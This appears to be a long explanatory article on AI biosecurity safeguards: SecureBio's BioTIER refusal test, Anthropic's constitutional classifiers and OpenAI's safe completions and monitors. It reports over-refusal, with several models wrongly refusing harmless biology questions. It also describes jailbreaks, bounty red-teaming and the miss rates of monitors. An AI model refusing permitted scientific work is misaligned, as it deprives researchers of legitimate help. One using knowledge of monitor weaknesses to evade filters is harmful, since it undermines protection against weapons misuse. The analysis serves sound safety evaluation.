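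SecureBio now runs the test regularly and puts the scores on the public dashboard it launched in June 2026 for its other AI tests. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), published on 12 November, covers runs from 6 October to early November. Most models' scores held steady over that month. Grok 4.7, a successor to Grok 4.20, went from refusing 88.5% of restricted questions to refusing about 80%, while it answered slightly more of the harmless questions. The other large change was in Claude Opus 5.5, which went from answering 37.3% of the harmless questions to 56.7% within a week as Anthropic relaxed its filters. Developers describe a model's safeguards in a system card, which they publish at release, so the card would not include these changes.

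SecureBio attributes both changes to the number of API-level blocks. The Grok result is a little surprising because LatchBio, a biology software company, had found that nearly all of Grok 4.6's refusals came from the model itself. The two results are not strictly comparable, since LatchBio used research tasks and SecureBio uses single questions, but they suggest that xAI, Grok's developer, relied more on filters in the later of the two versions.

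Users notice this kind of instability too. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), written by a researcher, complains that the sensitivity of Claude's safeguards fluctuates even within one release. In the same week, a Claude Opus model refused test questions about the structure of DNA and the meaning of "k-mer" (a short run of letters in a genetic sequence) but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. This is one person's experience, and the inconsistency could come from the wording of the questions or from changes to the filter.

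### Two layers behind one score

A refusal rate counts both the requests the model declines and those the provider's filters block, so a strong filter can hide the fact that the model itself rarely refuses. SecureBio found an example while testing GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. OpenAI supplied several versions with different safeguards, and SecureBio tested them with requests for help evading the safety screening of DNA orders. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that with the filters switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of these requests. Earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them under the same conditions.

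With the normal filters on, every version refused every request, so someone testing the finished product would not have noticed the problem. The model's own refusals still matter, because an attacker may find a way past the filters and a developer may switch them off for trusted users. After hearing about the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request with the filters off.

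Comparing scores from before and after a release can be misleading for the same reason. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI had turned off the model's biology filters, and GPT-5.5 refused fewer restricted questions than GPT-5.4 had with its filters on. SecureBio drew no conclusion about how GPT-5.5 would behave in public use. It ran BioTIER on the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only after the limited release. That model refused 66% of the high-risk questions and answered 99% of the safe ones.

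### Does refusing more mean helping less?

In the spring results, greater strictness seems to reduce helpfulness only slightly up to a point, and then more sharply. Grok 4.20 refused 80% of the restricted questions and still answered at least 95% of the harmless ones. Among the 52 models, every one that refused more than 90% of the restricted questions also refused at least 10% of the harmless ones.

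Gemini's change over the summer is better evidence than a comparison between different models, because much less varies when the same model is tested twice. Google's filter stopped about 111 more restricted questions, while the share of harmless questions that Gemini answered changed by at most about two percentage points, or roughly three questions out of 144. This suggests that, at that level of strictness, Google could add a lot of protection with almost no loss of help for the users this test represents.

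It is harder to say whether the trade-off is unavoidable above 90%, because all the models in that range came from Anthropic. The trade-off may reflect the limits of current filters or one company's preference for a wide safety margin. SecureBio's comparison of refusals partly supports the second explanation. Anthropic's models were more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones, and blocking conceptual questions inevitably blocks some textbook biology.

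The differences among Anthropic's own models also suggest that some of the wrong refusals were avoidable. Sonnet 4.6 refused about six more of the restricted questions than Opus 4.8 (1.5 percentage points), and at least 14 more of the harmless ones. A developer who is very concerned about answering any dangerous question might accept that exchange, but Opus 4.8 came within about six questions of the strictest score with far fewer wrong refusals.

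Grok 4.7 later came close to filling the gap. In early October it refused 88.5% of the restricted questions and answered about 97% of the harmless ones, a better combination than any model in the spring panel achieved. That performance did not last, and nobody outside xAI knows whether the company loosened the filter because of user complaints, running costs or something else.

In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the trade-off is "real but bounded". SecureBio argues that the overcautious models mostly make errors of judgement at the edge of risk, and that developers could correct many of them with a clearer definition of what is dangerous. The paper's breakdown of wrong refusals largely supports this. It counts the harmless questions that the two most overcautious models refused in at least seven of ten runs:

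| Model | Close-to-boundary questions wrongly refused | Other harmless questions wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23 of 60 (38%) | 10 of 84 (12%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21 of 60 (35%) | 7 of 84 (8%) |

Models were three to four times as likely to refuse a question close to the boundary as one far from it. Refusals were especially common on pathogen evolution, where Sonnet 4.6 refused five of the six questions. But the refusal rate for questions far from the boundary, shown in the right-hand column, was not negligible. Sonnet 4.6 refused half of the six questions about protein engineering, a field that produces new medicines and industrial enzymes. A better definition of the boundary might not fix those errors, because the questions are supposed to be far from it.

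So safeguards don't have to make a chatbot much less useful at the levels of strictness most developers have chosen. At the strictest levels, part of the loss in usefulness seems to come from safeguards being poorly targeted. The evidence is weaker for detailed, practical questions from professional scientists, because the set of harmless questions includes relatively few of them.

### What the scores leave out

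BioTIER consists of single questions in English. Real users ask follow-up questions, rephrase a request after a refusal and write in other languages, and some deliberately try to get past the safeguards. A model with a high score could still fail under any of these conditions. SecureBio plans to add longer conversations, more languages and deliberate attempts to bypass safeguards.

The scores also measure whether a model answers, not how good the answer is. A confident but wrong reply to a restricted question counts against a model as much as an accurate one. SecureBio therefore treats the results as an upper limit on the information a model gives away, and does not claim to measure uplift. The trial with novices showed how much can go wrong between reading an answer and succeeding in the lab. For harmless questions, the test likewise counts refusals without estimating how much each one hinders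 the person who asked.

SecureBio developed the tiers with RAND, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (a British think tank), the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund and experts at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The official control lists provide an outside reference for some of the questions, but assigning questions to tiers still depends on expert judgement, and SecureBio acknowledges that some borderline cases may remain. Most outsiders cannot check these judgements, because publishing hundreds of questions about dangerous biology would defeat the purpose. Developers and researchers have to apply for access.

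Several AI companies helped pay for BioTIER's development. SecureBio says that none of its funders influenced the questions or the analysis. Under its general rules for testing models, SecureBio accepts no payment that depends on the results, forbids companies to train on its tests and keeps some questions private. If a model does much better on the shared questions than on the private ones, it was probably trained on the shared ones. SecureBio also uses the restricted tiers to decide what to remove from its own reports before publishing them.

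A low score on the restricted questions may mean that a developer disagrees with where SecureBio draws the line or that its filter is faulty, and the single figure doesn't show which. A model that refused every question in the Catastrophe Avoidance tier and answered every question in the dual-use tier would score 249 out of 398, or 63%, close to GPT-5.5's score in May. Some developers might defend that as a sensible policy because many scientists and students use the dual-use methods. A model with a faulty filter could get the same 63% while failing to refuse over a third of the most dangerous questions.

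Reflection published separate figures for Beam, and they resemble the second case. Beam refused 62.9% of the Catastrophe Avoidance questions and 67.3% of the dual-use ones, so it refused slightly less often in the tier that SecureBio considers worse. A developer who wants to give dual-use material only to verified researchers, and Catastrophe Avoidance material to nobody, needs a model or filter that can tell the two apart.

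## Claude Opus 4: a narrow block by classifiers

Anthropic tried to separate dangerous biology from the rest fourteen months before SecureBio published BioTIER. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, with classifiers that blocked a narrow range of answers about biological weapons but still let all users get answers to most biology questions. Anthropic did not know whether the model was dangerous enough to need the classifiers, and added them as a precaution.

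### A risk that Anthropic could not rule out

At the time, Anthropic chose its safeguards under the Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary rules that required stronger protection as models became more capable. Anthropic had released earlier Claude models under AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), which included refusal training and automated detection of misuse. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) added stronger defences against persistent misuse and against theft of the model's weights.

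A model needed ASL-3 protections once it could "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives an undergraduate degree as an example of such a background. A model could cross this threshold by helping people with ordinary training make known weapons.

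Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it stood that spring, the company could release a model under ASL-2 only if the model was far enough below the threshold, so it had to treat a doubtful case like a dangerous one. Anthropic had judged its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below, but had seen some improvement on weapons-related tests. It decided to protect its next top model in any case, partly to practise before the protections became essential. Anthropic said in *Activating ASL3 protections*, the announcement that accompanied the release, that it might remove or adjust the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model from the same generation, did not get these protections.

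Part of the evidence came from a planning exercise. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that people with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors.

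Other evidence was more reassuring. According to Anthropic's system card, quoted in The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code*, both new models still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. In a 2024 laboratory pilot, Anthropic had found no benefit from an earlier Claude, but the pilot had only eight participants and was unlikely to detect one. Active Site ran a much larger trial after the release, but even its results would not have let Anthropic rule out the risk.

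### Why the target was narrow

After consulting biosecurity specialists, Anthropic expected a non-expert attacker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, because making a weapon is difficult and attempts often fail. An isolated fact that anyone can look up would make little difference. The company therefore aimed the classifiers at sustained help with a whole project, and accepted that the chatbot might still give out some commonly available facts about weapons. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the ASL-3 threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

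A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards, and a *universal* jailbreak works on most questions in a subject. Someone who needs dozens of detailed answers needs something close to a universal jailbreak, so Anthropic concentrated on making universal jailbreaks hard to find.

Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that some biological weapons could kill people without causing a pandemic, and that the company was not trying to block every such misuse. "We're trying to really narrowly target the most pernicious," he said, as Perrigo reported in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Anthropic had a commercial reason to keep the block narrow, since a chatbot that refuses legitimate work loses customers to its rivals. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) also gives a safety reason, which is that a filter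 that gets in the way of few people leaves few with a reason to look for ways around it.

The assumption about time is the weak point, because a novice might get a good plan from a chatbot in a day and then carry it out alone. Anthropic said it had no confident view on how likely this was and provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis. The classifiers still give some protection because they assess each exchange as it happens.

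The block was also less narrow for virologists than for other users. Before the release, Anthropic ran the classifiers on several sets of questions, counting a question as blocked if the classifiers stopped either the request or the answer. They blocked every question from an internal exercise about planning an attack, 64.6% of the questions in WMDP and 72.3% of those in the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic presented these figures as evidence of good coverage, but working virologists ask much the same questions as those in the Virology Capabilities Test and could have seen a 72.3% block rate as a serious obstacle.

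### From a written list to a working filter

Anthropic calls its filters constitutional classifiers because it builds them from a constitution, a written list of permitted and restricted content. The chemistry version it published permits topics such as common medicines, household chemicals and school experiments, and restricts content including the acquisition and production of chemical weapons. The post that introduced *Constitutional Classifiers* gives a simpler example, in which the list permits recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

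Anthropic sorted uses of Opus 4 into three groups: those it prohibits, those it clearly permits, and dual-use questions, which could be legitimate but are also relevant to weapons.

Anthropic uses a language model to turn the list into a large set of training examples for the classifier, so it does not have to wait for real attackers to provide them. A model without refusal training writes requests that cover each item, and then writes harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes accidental refusals, which would train the classifier incorrectly. Other programs translate and reword the examples, and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks. Contractors supply additional harmless questions.

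In the 2025 design, Anthropic then trained two classifiers, both adapted from existing language models. The request classifier receives the user's text inside a fixed question about whether the conversation is harmful, and it learns to predict the correct verdict as the next word. The answer classifier's task is harder because a chatbot displays its answer while still writing it. If the classifier waited for the full answer, either the user would face a long delay or the decision would come after the text had already been shown.

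The answer classifier therefore scores the answer again after every *token*, a word or piece of a word. Each score estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, based on the text so far. If the score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. An answer that opens with general safety advice may score low for several sentences, but its score should rise if the text moves on to restricted production details.

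In training, the classifier sees complete answers that already have a label, *y*, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. For an answer of *T* tokens, *Constitutional Classifiers* gives the quantity that training tries to make small as

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\ p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

The sum adds a penalty at every position *T′*, which is large when the classifier is confident but wrong about the answer as a whole. The other term maintains the model's general ability to predict text, and λ sets that term's weight. Later in training, Anthropic gradually replaces the score at each position with the highest score so far. This matches how the filter works in use, where a single score above the threshold ends the answer.

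An answer classifier could recognise harmful text but stop it too late. Anthropic tested a version on 10,000 answers to adversarial prompts and judged that in 1.17% of cases, too much harmful text had appeared before the cut-off.

Anthropic limited the number of wrong blocks and then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within that limit. On one public collection of longer chatbot conversations, for example, the classifiers could raise the refusal rate by no more than half a percentage point. This method avoids the guesswork of putting a number on the harm from a catastrophe, which the cost rule for classifier errors requires, but the choice of limit still depends on how bad the company thinks a missed danger would be.

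### What rewriting the list changes

When Anthropic changes the list, for example from chemistry to biology, it can generate new examples and train new classifiers without retraining the chatbot. Anthropic reported that producing a revised classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, although deploying it could take days.

The permitted side of the list mattered as much as the restricted side. Including the examples generated from it improved the classifiers' detection of attacks by more than 40%. The likely reason is the limit on wrong blocks. A classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a high threshold to stay within that limit, which lets more dangerous text through. Anthropic could also reduce wrong blocks by finding harmless topics that one version refused too often and adding them to the next version's list.

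A better list and better training reduced refusals. An early prototype, which Anthropic tuned for maximum protection, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial chatbot. After Anthropic expanded the permitted side of the list, reset the thresholds and improved the training data, a system for the same broad range of weapons refused about 1.74%. A system with a list for chemical weapons alone added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. The comparison is rough because the lists differed in more than length, but it suggests that a narrower target leads to fewer refusals.

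### What the 2025 figures mean

The best-known results come from that chemical-weapons system, which guarded a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic tested it on about 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The set included many of the most effective known techniques, and Anthropic had removed any prompts that failed even on a model without refusal training. The 86% is therefore the success rate of selected attacks, and plain requests for dangerous information would succeed much less often.

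The refusal rate on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the increase was not statistically significant, so the true increase could have been somewhat larger or close to zero.

The classifiers had a bigger effect on users with chemistry questions. In a separate set of 1,000 chemistry-related conversations from real users, the chatbot itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, roughly doubling the refusals. Even so, 93% of the conversations went ahead.

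The classifiers also increased the computation needed to run the chatbot by 23.7%. For a company that answers millions of questions a day, this limits how large and thorough a classifier can be. For Opus 4, Anthropic used smaller classifiers than the ones in its largest human tests, and it warned that the deployed system might be less robust than those tests implied.

### A cheaper design in January 2026

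Anthropic redesigned the system in the second *Constitutional Classifiers* paper, published in January 2026. The 2025 answer classifier evaluated answers without the request, which made some of them hard to interpret. Its replacement evaluates the request and the answer together. Running a capable classifier this way on every exchange took about 50% more compute than the old system, so Anthropic added a first check that uses little compute and selects which exchanges go to the capable classifier.

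The first check is a *probe*, a simple formula applied to the chatbot's internal activity while it writes. The chatbot already computes this activity to produce its answer, so the probe requires almost no extra computation. It multiplies each internal value by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. During training, Anthropic averages the score over 16 consecutive tokens so that one alarming word doesn't cause a harmless passage to be flagged.

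If the probe's score is high, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier adapted from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The final score combines both opinions:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. The second check also makes scientists less likely to be wrongly refused. On its own, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, but in the new design its flags trigger the second check instead of a refusal.

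Anthropic ran this system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a "shadow deployment", meaning that it scored live conversations without acting on them. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage for a closer look, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the computation for traffic to Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the system of early 2025.

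The company describes the refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. That comparison flatters the new design, because the 0.38% came from a different list, a different model and a small sample. The 2026 paper also gives figures for an updated version of the older design:

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
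| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger classifier if needed | 3.5 | 0.050% |

By this measure, refusals fell by about a third, and two of the alternatives had even fewer refusals than the final system. Costs fell much more, by over 96%. This can help users too, because a company that spends little on screening ordinary conversations can afford a better classifier for the doubtful ones.

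### Exemptions, bounties and repairs

Anthropic offered exemptions to organisations whose work the classifiers would block. Its staff checked by hand that an applicant was a legitimate organisation, had followed Anthropic's rules and kept its systems secure. Approved users could work without some of the blocks, but Anthropic continued to monitor their use and could switch the classifiers back on. This early scheme was for organisations that already had a relationship with Anthropic, so it did little for students or independent researchers.

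Anthropic also paid outsiders to attack the system. Rewards for a universal jailbreak ranged from $1,500 to $26,000, depending on how well it worked. The company estimated that a good jailbreak took a skilled tester about 50 hours. It also hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. Finally, it ran slower, more accurate classifiers over past conversations to find what the live classifiers had missed.

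Once Anthropic learns of a new attack, it can have a language model write many variations on it and train the classifiers on those. The company tried this on about 16,000 prompts from its earlier tests. Training on variations of the older half cut the success rate of the newer half from 11% to 0.53%. But the classifiers also wrongly blocked more of a set of graduate-level biology questions, 21.5% instead of 17.9%. Anthropic thought that training on more examples of harmless advanced biology would probably correct this. Without that step, each round of retraining could make the chatbot a little less useful to biologists.

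### Who checks the line

Anthropic wrote the policy, decided that Opus 4 might meet the threshold, drew up the list and then judged its own safeguards to be sufficient. Perrigo points out that the policy was voluntary and that the only outside penalty for breaking it was damage to the company's reputation. Critics also feared that companies would abandon such policies as competition grew.

The policy required safeguards that were "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse, and Anthropic acknowledged that people could reasonably read this in several ways. It read the phrase as requiring significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. A stricter reading would have required protection against every path. Under its reading, Anthropic could accept that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak might be available on up to one day in every five to ten. The company published a redacted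 report and kept the details of the threats internal, so outsiders have to trust its account of which paths are most likely.

Ho and Berg argue that AI companies have an incentive to test too little or to understate dangers, because extra safeguards cause friction. Anthropic went against that incentive when it activated ASL-3, accepting restrictions it could not prove were necessary. The incentive is more worrying when a company decides how much to block, because a narrow block costs less and annoys fewer customers.

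Outside testing shows more about how strong the safeguards are than about what they should block. Testers have found some failures in Anthropic's classifiers, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models from several companies, found some in every company's system it examined. But AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that experts needed 40 times as long to get past the later model's biological safeguards. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours. Several hours of work would seriously hinder a casual user but only slightly hinder a determined expert. The announcement adds that protection still varies across companies.

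Anthropic's paid testers also had less success against the 2026 design, with serious failures falling from about 19 per million attempts under the older design to about 5. The lower figure comes from a single case in 198,000 attempts, so the difference could be due to chance. But the testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours, which is fairly good evidence that one is hard to find.

BioTIER is better evidence of where Anthropic draws the line between allowed and blocked questions, because SecureBio decided independently what a chatbot should refuse. Anthropic's best-protected models were the strictest in the test, which gives little support to the suspicion that the company lets dangerous questions through to please customers. However, the results are from 2026, when Anthropic was moving towards wider blocks, so they cannot show exactly where the line was for Opus 4.

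The critics were right that a voluntary policy can change. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the rules in force when Opus 4 was released set out capability levels and the safeguards each one required. Nine months after the release, Anthropic (2026) replaced those rules with a new version, which it said would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has a section on external review of the company's risk reports, including how to select the reviewers and what access they get. Outside reviewers could test Anthropic's judgement that its safeguards are sufficient, but the company still writes the list that its classifiers enforce.

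## ChatGPT: general answers without laboratory detail

The classifiers on Claude Opus 4 blocked a narrow range of weapons topics and allowed most other discussion of biology. A month later, OpenAI published a policy that limits its models' answers by level of detail as well as topic. ChatGPT may discuss sensitive areas of biology with anyone, but it should not give instructions that someone could follow in a laboratory.

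### The policy of June 2025

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) says the company's models refuse requests that are explicitly harmful or would enable a biological weapon. On dual-use subjects, such as virology experiments, immunology and genetic engineering, the models offer "high-level insights" but withhold step-by-step instructions and help with laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI wants these answers to add to an expert's understanding without giving a novice enough detail to misuse. ChatGPT can therefore explain how viruses enter cells, but it should give only general advice to a researcher whose virus experiment keeps failing.

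OpenAI wrote the policy because it expected its next models to reach the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. In biology, a High model could give novices with basic relevant training enough help to create biological or chemical threats. This threshold is close to the one that triggered Anthropic's ASL-3 protections. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until it is confident that its safeguards reduce the risk enough.

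OpenAI also said it would not wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection was enough. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), an executive at the company said that detecting misuse requires "near perfection" and that human reviewers must quickly catch whatever the automated systems miss.

### Safe completions

A policy like this needs a model that can do something between answering and refusing, and OpenAI had trained its earlier models to do one or the other. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how this training can fail, using o3, an OpenAI model from early 2025. The model gave a full technical answer to a question about setting off fireworks from a distance, but refused outright when asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious words. Its response depended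 on the question's apparent intent, which changed with the phrasing.

For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to *safe completions*, which means training the model to judge its own answer. The model answers harmless questions in full, gives general guidance when the policy restricts the details, and declines when it can't safely help even in part, giving a brief reason and suggesting alternatives. The test is now whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier, which OpenAI calls "meaningful facilitation", rather than whether the user is seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. If a user says outright that they want to hurt someone, the model should refuse to give even general information.

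The training has two stages. First, a reasoning model receives each question together with the written policy, works out what the policy allows and writes an answer. OpenAI filters out the unsafe answers and trains the new model to produce the same reasoning and answer from the question alone, so that it learns to apply the policy without having the text in front of it. In the second stage the new model writes its own answers, and scoring models grade each one for helpfulness (*h*) and safety (*s*), both between 0 and 1. The reward is the product:

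$$r = h \times s$$

OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a post that summarises the research, uses the fireworks question as its example. GPT-5 declined to give the electrical settings. It pointed to the safety standards and the manufacturer's data sheet, and offered a circuit template with symbols in place of numbers. With invented scores, the reward for three possible answers might look like this:

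| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the settings | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| A flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Standards, data sheet and blank template | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

Training pushes the model towards the last answer. If the user had asked why fireworks have different colours, a full answer would score 1.0 on both counts, and the same formula would favour it. The general answer still inconveniences a professional setting up a display, who has to look up every number elsewhere.

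Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, some of them harmless, the two versions were about equally safe, but the one trained with safe completions scored roughly 0.5 points higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, because a flat refusal gets one point and a refusal with concrete alternatives gets up to three. A model that has learned to add alternatives is therefore bound to score higher.

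The human reviewers' ratings are more persuasive, because the reviewers had no such scale and did not see OpenAI's policy. They compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, only some of which concerned biology. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53% of the time and the other answer 30% of the time. They rated 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, compared with 87% of the others.

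Yuan and colleagues also found that the mistakes became less serious. A grading model rated the potential harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers to the biology prompts, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 is newer and more capable, so the training method may not explain the whole difference, but the matched pair differed in the same direction. It makes sense that a model that usually leaves out details would leave out some even when it misjudges a question.

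### Why OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High

ChatGPT agent was the first product that OpenAI classified as High for biological risk, Fortune (2025) reported in July. The agent can browse websites, run code and work through a long task on a user's behalf. High means that a product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but applied the label as a precaution.

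OpenAI's previous models had already been on the cusp of High, and the agent was a little better. OpenAI reasoned that minor improvements could add up, so a company that waited for one decisive jump might pass the threshold without noticing. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, praised the decision in its assessment *Risky Business* as an example for other developers.

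The test results were mixed:

- On 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, the agent beat the average human score of 40%, but so did every other OpenAI model in the comparison, including the much older GPT-4o. The agent did no better than its predecessors.
- On 108 open-ended questions about errors in published laboratory protocols, it did better than the other models but worse than the median expert, who scored 42%. The experts were 19 scientists with doctorates.
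- On a multiple-choice test of obscure practical knowledge related to biological threats, every model beat 63%, the 80th-percentile score among experts with doctorates. None reached 80%, the score obtained by taking the experts' most common answer to each question.

Experts scored 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the figure that OpenAI's later system cards use. The 40% is well above that, so it probably reflects more lenient scoring.

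SecureBio found that the agent's main advantage was searching the literature. The agent correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that required finding and combining publications, while o3 averaged 1.5. On tasks that did not depend on many sources, the agent performed about as well as o3.

OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to each spend three to five hours with a version of the agent that had no refusal training. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, because they already have laboratory experience and judgement and the agent could reduce days of reading to minutes. They thought an undergraduate would still need practical skills. The experts worried most about a persistent, resourceful novice, though they noted that the agent still gave wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

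This judgement does not fit the High threshold well, because that threshold is about novices. OpenAI recognised the problem and added a second scenario to its planning, in which the model helps experts create, modify or deploy known biological threats.

### The layers behind the model

OpenAI sorts biological content into three categories and uses them both to train the model and to run the filters around it:

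| Category | What it covers | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weaponization | Help with weapons work that is unlikely to have a legitimate use | A refusal |
| High-risk dual-use biology | Help that would meaningfully advance the design, modification, growth or deployment of a self-replicating biological agent | No detailed, actionable help |
| Low-risk dual-use biology | General explanations and overviews that would not directly equip someone to do an experiment | An answer |

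The middle category is broad. OpenAI acknowledges that it includes beneficial work on vaccines and medicines.

The model's training is the first layer of safeguards. OpenAI tested it on difficult prompts from specialists who were trying to extract forbidden information. The agent responded safely to 87.9% of the prompts, compared with 77.9% for an older model, o4-mini. The remaining layers have to catch the 12.1% that the agent did not answer safely.

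Two monitors check the user's messages, the agent's use of outside tools and the final answer. The first is a fast classifier that only detects whether the text is about biology. If it is, the second, a reasoning model, determines which category the content belongs to and whether the user may see it. OpenAI reports each monitor's *recall*, the share of relevant items it catches, and *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct.

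| Monitor | Task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Find conversations about biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Second | Find weapons content and high-risk dual-use help | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The first monitor's false alarms do little harm because they only lead to a closer check. The second monitor's errors matter more. It missed about one in six of the items it should have caught, and about a third of the items it flagged were acceptable. OpenAI tested it on deliberately hard examples, including jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk biology. In ordinary use it would probably miss a smaller share, but a larger share of its flags could be false because dangerous requests are rare. OpenAI favoured recall and acknowledges that the system will sometimes block safe uses.

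In the last layer, automated systems and human reviewers, including specialists in biological threats, look for accounts whose users are trying to create a weapon. OpenAI can ban these users, tries to stop them from returning under another account, and may tell the police in extreme cases. It tested this process on two days of traffic from its own testers. The system flagged every active tester for human review, and staff banned their accounts. These testers were trying hard to misuse the product, so the test shows that the process works on blatant cases but gives little evidence about whether it would catch a user who patiently asks one modest question at a time.

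OpenAI also tested whether the finished product would help novices. People without a biology background took two one-hour quizzes about dangerous biological agents, one with search engines alone and one with ChatGPT agent as well. On one subject, the average score was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. On the other, it was 37.8% without the agent and 36.9% with it. OpenAI had designed the study to detect only a large effect, and the results are fairly good evidence against one, though a smaller effect remains possible. The safeguards were on, so the scores reflect the help people got from the protected product, not the information the model could provide without safeguards.

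### GPT-5.6: fewer needless refusals

OpenAI soon extended the approach beyond the agent. It trained every GPT-5 model with safe completions and treated the version that reasons before answering as High. GPT-5.5 Instant later became the first of OpenAI's faster everyday models to receive that classification. In July 2026, OpenAI classified all three GPT-5.6 models as High, including the two cheaper ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) still describes the High classification as a precaution and says that further laboratory trials with novices could change the conclusion.

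The card compares how several generations of models respond to biology prompts when the outside monitors are off:

| Model | Safe responses to severe-risk prompts | Safe responses to dual-use prompts | Harmless prompts not wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 90.0% | 92.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |

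Safe completions did not remove the trade-off between wrongly refusing harmless prompts and giving unsafe answers. GPT-5.4 was the safest of the four models, but it wrongly refused about 30% of the harmless prompts. Over the next two generations, OpenAI cut that to about 1%, while the share of unsafe responses to dual-use prompts rose from 4.5% to 8.9%. The change from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol looks reasonable, since wrong refusals fell by 7 points and unsafe answers rose by 1.5 points in each of the other columns, but it relies on the monitors to catch the additional unsafe answers.

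In the same release, OpenAI strengthened the monitors by adding classifiers to Sol and Terra, the two larger models. These classifiers monitor the model's internal activity as it writes, much like the probe in Anthropic's 2026 design. When a classifier detects a worrying pattern, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check determines whether to block the rest or let it continue.

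On a new set of hard biology examples, the monitors together caught 94.8% of what they should have. About one in twenty still got through, which falls short of "near perfection". OpenAI, like Anthropic, expects an attacker to need many answers, so it worries less about a single miss. But a universal jailbreak can get one dangerous answer after another past the filter, so OpenAI tries to find such jailbreaks before attackers do. If misses were independent, the chance of five dangerous answers in a row getting past a filter with this recall would be less than one in a million.

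### A boundary that moves with the user

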